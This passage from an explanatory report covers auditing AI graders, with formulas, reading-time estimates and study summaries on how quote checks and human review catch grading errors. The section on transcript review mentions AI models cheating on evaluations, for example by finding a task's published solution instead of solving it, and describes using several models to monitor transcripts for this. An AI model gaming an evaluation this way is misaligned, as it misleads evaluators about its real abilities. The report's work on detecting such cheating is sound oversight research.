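The auditor can then estimate how many of the grader's mistakes were among the flagged verdicts:

`share of wrong verdicts caught = f × w / [f × w + (1 − f) × r]`

If the auditor already knows the share e of all verdicts that are wrong, for example from a set of texts that people have graded, no sample is needed:

`r = (e − f × w) / (1 − f)`

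The formulas assume that the auditor always recognises a wrong verdict.

The invented grader in the table of responses to failed checks gave 1,000 verdicts, 100 of them wrong. Quotes failed the check on 60 verdicts, 20 of them wrong. Reading those 60 verdicts catches 20 of the 100 errors, and 8.5% of the other 940 verdicts are still wrong. Reading 60 verdicts at random would catch about 6 errors. A check beats random reading only if flagged verdicts are wrong more often than those that passed (w is higher than r).

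The random sample has to be fairly large. If an auditor reads n passing verdicts and finds none wrong, the error rate among all passing verdicts could still be as high as about 3/n (the upper limit at 95% confidence). Showing that the rate is below about 2% therefore takes 150 verdicts with no errors.

### TenetBench's quotes at two minutes each

The TenetBench counts from Anichkov and colleagues show how strongly the matching rule affects reading time. The table assumes a person needs two minutes per verdict.

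| Verdicts to read | Number | Share | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| All violation verdicts with a quote to check | 1,343 | 100% | 45 |
| Quote is not an exact match | 506 | 37.7% | 17 |
| Quote not found when formatting is ignored | 218 | 16.2% | 7 |
| Quote not in the answer in any form | 85 | 6.3% | 3 |

Ignoring formatting is the easiest way to save time, and it removes nearly ten hours of reading. Cutting the verdicts to audit from 218 to 85 is riskier because some of the shortened quotes may have changed the meaning.

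These hours don't measure how many wrong verdicts the auditor would find. Suppose that 134 of the 1,343 verdicts, about 10%, are wrong. If the 85 verdicts with absent quotes are wrong as often as the rest, spending three hours reading them would catch 8 or 9 of the 134, or about 6%. If all 85 are wrong, reading them would catch 63%. Estimating the actual share requires human labels on the flagged verdicts and on a sample of the others. A sample of 150 passing verdicts would take another five hours.

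The 1,343 verdicts also cover only some of the 9,450 answers the grader judged. Most of its missed violations would be among the roughly 8,100 answers with no quote in this check. Reading all of those answers would take 270 hours, so an auditor would have to rely on a random sample of them too.

The two-minute figure is an assumption, but it is the right order of magnitude. *A Model-Conditional Audit of Decision-Valid Quotienting for Repeated LLM Verifiers* (2026) comes closest to a timed audit of AI verdicts. People or a separate program reviewed 128 items from each of four groups and saw the AI verifier's raw evidence. Review took 2.18 minutes per item where the system had accepted the result by a wide margin, 2.73 where the margin was narrow, 3.07 where it had abstained and 3.41 where the verifier had failed. These times are best treated as a rough guide, because some of the study's figures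 may be weighted. It reports 94.78% agreement for one group, which no whole number out of 128 can produce.

If flagged verdicts also take longer to read in rubric grading, the saving in hours will be smaller than the saving in verdicts. If a flagged verdict took three minutes to read and a pass took two, reading the 506 exact-match failures, which are 38% of the verdicts, would take 48% as long as reading everything.

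### Sixty answers out of 576

*Retrieved but Not Read*, an Imperial College London study of how models use web pages, has the labels that TenetBench's quote counts lack, but for answering models instead of graders. The researchers collected 225 facts that had changed after the models' training data ended. In one test, a model had to find the one outdated line in a short fact sheet. For example, a sheet about Bernardo Silva still had him playing for Manchester City after his move to Real Madrid. A model failed if it missed the outdated line or accepted the whole sheet. The researchers also recorded whether the page the model cited for that line contradicted the model's claim about it.

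The cited page contradicted the model in 53 of 91 failed answers and in 7 of 485 sound ones. An auditor who read only those 60 answers would catch 58% of the failures. Of the 516 unread answers, 38 would be failures, an error rate of 7.4%, compared with 15.8% across all 576 answers. At two minutes per answer, reading the 60 would take two hours, while reading all 576 would take 19. Catching 58% of the failures by reading answers at random would take about 11 hours.

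The pooled result hides large differences between models:

| Answering model | Answers | Failures | Answers to read | Failures caught | Error rate in the rest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All seven setups | 576 | 91 | 60 | 58% | 7.4% |
| Gemma 4 31B with reasoning | 86 | 17 | 17 | 94% | 1.4% |
| Qwen3 8B | 98 | 31 | 16 | 42% | 22.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 147 | 12 | 1 | 0% | 8.2% |

The check would have worked almost perfectly on Gemma and caught nothing on Luna, although the Luna result is based on only 12 failures. Checking a citation won't reveal that an answer is outdated if the cited page is outdated too. In another of the study's tests, Luna named Alex Chriss as PayPal's chief executive five months after Enrique Lores had taken over, and cited an old article on the company's website.

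These percentages cover only the 576 answers with a citation for the outdated line that the researchers could grade. Adding up the study's results for all fact-sheet checks gives 272 failures in 1,543 answers. Two-thirds of those failures had no such citation, partly because one of the three prompt versions didn't ask for sources. The 53 failures are therefore only 19% of the total. An auditor who also read the 967 answers without a gradable citation would read 1,027 answers, two-thirds of the whole set, and see 86% of the failures. Someone auditing a grader has the same problem with verdicts that don't include a quote.

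Another reason the estimate is optimistic is that a person read each of the 60 contradictions before the researchers counted it. Code or a model working alone would raise some false alarms and miss some contradictions, so an auditor would have to read more answers to catch the same failures, or would catch fewer.

### Code, then a model that can only pass, then people

The way the Imperial College researchers produced those labels is itself a good example of dividing work between software and people. Grading had three stages:

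1. Code settled everything mechanical. It compared the value in the reply with terms derived from the fact, required each quote to match the archived page exactly, and tested each citation against what the reply had said, not against the true answer.
2. A language model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, handled cases that the code couldn't decide. It read the archived page without seeing the reply and had to support each finding with a word-for-word quote, which code then looked for in the page. It could only pass an answer.
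3. People decided everything else, including cases where the model's finding was negative or split, or where code couldn't find its quote.

The model came from a different family than the models under test. Before using it for a type of question, the researchers required it to match at least 90% of the verdicts people had already given and to pass no case that a person had failed. It agreed with people in 30 of 31 cases on whether a cited page supported the answer.

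The model can pass answers but not fail them, so its false alarms don't affect the results. If it wrongly flags a sound citation, a person reads the case and corrects the mistake, which takes a few minutes. A wrong pass is more dangerous because normally nobody reads it, so the researchers audited the passes. They kept a fixed 5% of cases away from the model and graded them by hand, and a person regraded a random 10% of the model's passes without seeing its decision. The plan was to continue this second audit until 300 passes had been regraded without an error.

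The person agreed with the model on 181 of 194 audited passes. If the model was wrong in all 13 disagreements, 6.7% of its passes were wrong, with a 95% interval of about 4% to 11%. The true rate may be lower, because the human grades weren't perfectly consistent. When the researchers regraded some of their own cases blind, they matched their earlier decisions on 96 of 103 in one check and 28 of 31 in another. A further 41 cases showed that the model called sound citations unsupported for some facts about living people. The researchers say this changed none of the reported rates.

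The researchers hand-graded 4,108 answers, on 3,856 grading cards. The study collected more than 30,000 replies, so there was at most about one hand grade for every seven replies. Grading by code probably reduced the reading most, because most prompts made the models end with a fixed answer line, which code can mark easily. Few rubric criteria are that easy for code to mark.

The language model saved less work. If the 194 audited passes were the full 10% sample, the model passed about 1,940 answers, and people did not have to read roughly 1,750 of them. Without the model, people would have graded nearly 5,900 answers by hand instead of 4,108, so it removed about 30% of the work that the code had left.

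A rubric grader's verdicts could go through the same stages. Code would check that the quotes exist, a support checker could clear verdicts but never reject them, and people would read the uncleared verdicts and a sample of the cleared ones.

### How long people take to check evidence

Several studies have timed people checking text from answering models against different kinds of evidence. An early one, *Towards Verifiable Text Generation with Symbolic References* (Torroba Hennigen, Shen and colleagues, 2023), used a method called SymGen to have a model write basketball reports in which each number linked to a field in the match statistics. Sixty people each judged four reports, two with links and two without. Some reports contained a planted error, a number from the wrong field that was off by no more than 2.

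*Attribute First, then Generate* (2024) compared citations of short passages with citations of whole documents. People decided whether the cited text fully supported a sentence, which is also the task in a human support check. In *HoT*, a later study of highlighted facts, 63 students had up to two minutes to decide whether a model's answer was correct. In their experiment, Irons and colleagues compared a full article with three retrieved paragraphs.

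| Study | Evidence compared | Time per item | Finding errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Torroba Hennigen and colleagues | No links, then links to data | 2.50 to 1.98 min | No difference |
| *Attribute First, then Generate*, summaries | Whole documents, then short passages | 47 to 22 s | Not measured |
| *Attribute First, then Generate*, answers to questions | Whole documents, then short passages | 59 to 35 s | Not measured |
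| *HoT* | No highlights, then highlights | 62 to 47 s | Fell from 72% to 55% of wrong answers |
| Irons and colleagues | Full article, then three paragraphs | 46 to 33 s | About 74% and 81% of wrong details (estimated from averages) |

Precise evidence reduced reading time by 20% to 53%. If quotes had a similar effect on rubric grading, they would lower t_f and t_p in the effort formula, and an auditor would save time without skipping any verdicts. But the studies that timed whole documents against short passages also found that short passages can leave out supporting details. For the summaries in *Attribute First, then Generate*, people found full support for 89.3% of sentences when given whole documents and 79.9% when given short passages. (For answers to questions, support rose from 87.6% to 94.4% with short passages.) About 42% of the sentences without full support had partial support,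 and the missing details were often in the same sentence as the cited passage or the next one. An auditor who has to look for them loses some of the time saved.

In the *HoT* experiment, highlights made people faster but also more trusting. They recognised correct answers slightly more often and wrong ones much less often. Half of the answers were wrong, so we can infer from the average times that people caught about 21 wrong answers per hour of reading, with or without highlights. Measuring an auditing tool only by minutes per verdict can therefore be misleading.

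The retrieved paragraphs in the experiment by Irons and colleagues seem to have had no such drawback, but that may not hold for criteria that depend on a whole text. On details that required a list or a summary, people were more accurate with the full article than with an explanation. They also scored higher with the article than with the paragraphs, though that difference could be due to chance.

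Studies of AI graders usually measure human auditing by the number of items checked, not the time it takes. *AURA* (2026), a method for choosing which of an AI grader's verdicts people should check, limits that checking to about 3% of the items. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) simulates audits that sample a model's answers according to its confidence, and measures how many human labels they need. *Pensieve Grader* (2025) does report time. Its developers say their software reduced grading time by 65% on average compared with traditional grading software, over more than 300,000 answers to university science and computing questions. That figure covers the whole process, from writing the rubric to giving feedback, so it doesn't show how much time checking quotes would save.

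### When readers get flagged verdicts wrong

The audit formulas assume a perfect reader. If readers reach the right decision on only a share h of the flagged verdicts, and nobody reads the passes, the final error rate is

`final error rate = (1 − f) × r + f × (1 − h)`

In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), Jain, Bridgers and colleagues measured all the parts of this formula at Google DeepMind. Their AI grader searched the web and judged whether sentences written by Gemini were accurate. It judged each sentence 50 times, and its confidence was the share of usable runs that agreed with the most common verdict. People took over the 280 of 1,918 sentences where confidence was 0.62 or lower, so sentences were flagged for low confidence rather than for a failed quote.

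The grader was right on 87.7% of all the sentences but only 60.5% of those 280. People therefore saw about 47% of the grader's mistakes by reading 15% of the sentences. Of the verdicts they didn't read, 7.6% were wrong. Perfect readers would have raised overall accuracy to 93.5%. The majority vote of real readers was right on 71.3% of the 280, which raised overall accuracy to 89.3%. The researchers chose the threshold using the same sentences, so these gains may be slightly too high.

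Showing people the search results and word-for-word quotes from web pages raised the accuracy of their majority vote to 84.5% on the flagged sentences, and overall accuracy to 91.3%. This evidence helped when the grader was right and did no detectable harm when the grader was wrong. When people also saw the grader's reasoning and verdict, they did worse on the grader's mistakes than people with no help. An auditing tool should therefore show the quote and its context first, and the grader's verdict only after the auditor has decided.

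The benefit of the quotes disappeared with practice. In a later round, unaided readers had improved from 75.1% to 82.7% accuracy on the full set, and quotes no longer made a significant difference on the flagged sentences. Showing readers the grader's full output, including its confidence, now made them less accurate.

Majority votes also use up much of the time saved. In the first round people gave 25.2 ratings per hour, so a single reading of all 1,918 sentences would take 76 hours. The majority votes used about 5.5 ratings per sentence, so at the same speed the 280 flagged sentences alone would take 61 hours. In a later round, people with quotes gave only 14.8 ratings per hour, and at that speed the flagged sentences would take 104 hours. The rounds used different sentences and different readers, so this doesn't show that quotes slow people down. But sending 15% of the verdicts to people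 doesn't reduce the work to 15% if each verdict needs several readers.

*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) found a similar limit on 122 questions where a model had low confidence. The model was wrong on 76 of them, so low confidence was a good sign of error. Showing people the model's two leading answers raised their accuracy by 17.4 percentage points on the questions it got right, but by only 5.3 points on those it got wrong, a gain that could be due to chance.

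### When people can't read everything, or have to

Some audits cover too many transcripts for people to review. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) had this problem when it looked for cheating in AI evaluations, such as a model finding the published solution to a task instead of solving it. According to CAISI's *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* (2025), three models reviewed each transcript. Each model gave a score, a confidence from 1 to 10, a justification and the relevant message numbers, and CAISI reported detections with an average confidence of at least 5.

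In a case like this, the useful measure is how many errors people find in the hours they have. The message numbers make each detection quicker to confirm, but they don't help people find cheating that all three reviewers missed. UK AISI's *A pipeline for transcript analysis using Inspect Scout* recommends comparing a subset of an AI scanner's results with human labels. For subjective questions, such as whether an output was harmful, it suggests having several people label each case, which multiplies the reading time.

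In other audits, people can skip cases only until someone acts on the results. *LLM-Assisted Review Prioritization for German Statutory Health Insurance Websites* (2026) describes a review in which a cheap model first set aside low-priority pages, a second model examined the rest, and code removed or downgraded findings without enough evidence. The researchers used the remaining findings only for overall statistics about patterns and workload. Before they could publicly criticise a page or an insurer, a person had to check the quote, its context, the legal or medical source and the counterarguments. The checks left fewer findings to consider, but did not reduce the reading required before each public claim.

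The saving can also be small because the grader isn't accurate enough. Nagl cites a calculus exam in which people had to grade about 70% of the items before the combined grading was as accurate as human grading. That would save at most about 30% of the reading, even if people checked no sample of the passed items and hard items took no longer to read than the rest.

The checks may not save any reading in German law exams, because the examiner must personally read and evaluate every script. Nagl therefore calls the model's proposal "a draft, not a filter". In the effort formula, f is therefore 1, however many quotes pass. Under EU data protection law, an examiner who simply adopts a model's grade also risks turning it into a fully automated decision, which the law allows only in limited cases.

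Quotes could still shorten the work on each script by taking the examiner straight to the passage behind each point. But human graders tend to move towards a grade they have already seen, so Nagl recommends that examiners form their own view before looking at the model's. An examiner who follows this advice has already read the script before seeing the quotes. Nagl lists the examiner's time among the outcomes that researchers still have to measure.

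Where examiners read every script anyway, the checks may be more useful for finding mistakes than for saving time. When researchers reviewed the largest differences between a model's grades and the professors' on US law exams, they found errors by both. If a model's grade differs from the examiner's, the examiner could reread the passage the model quoted.
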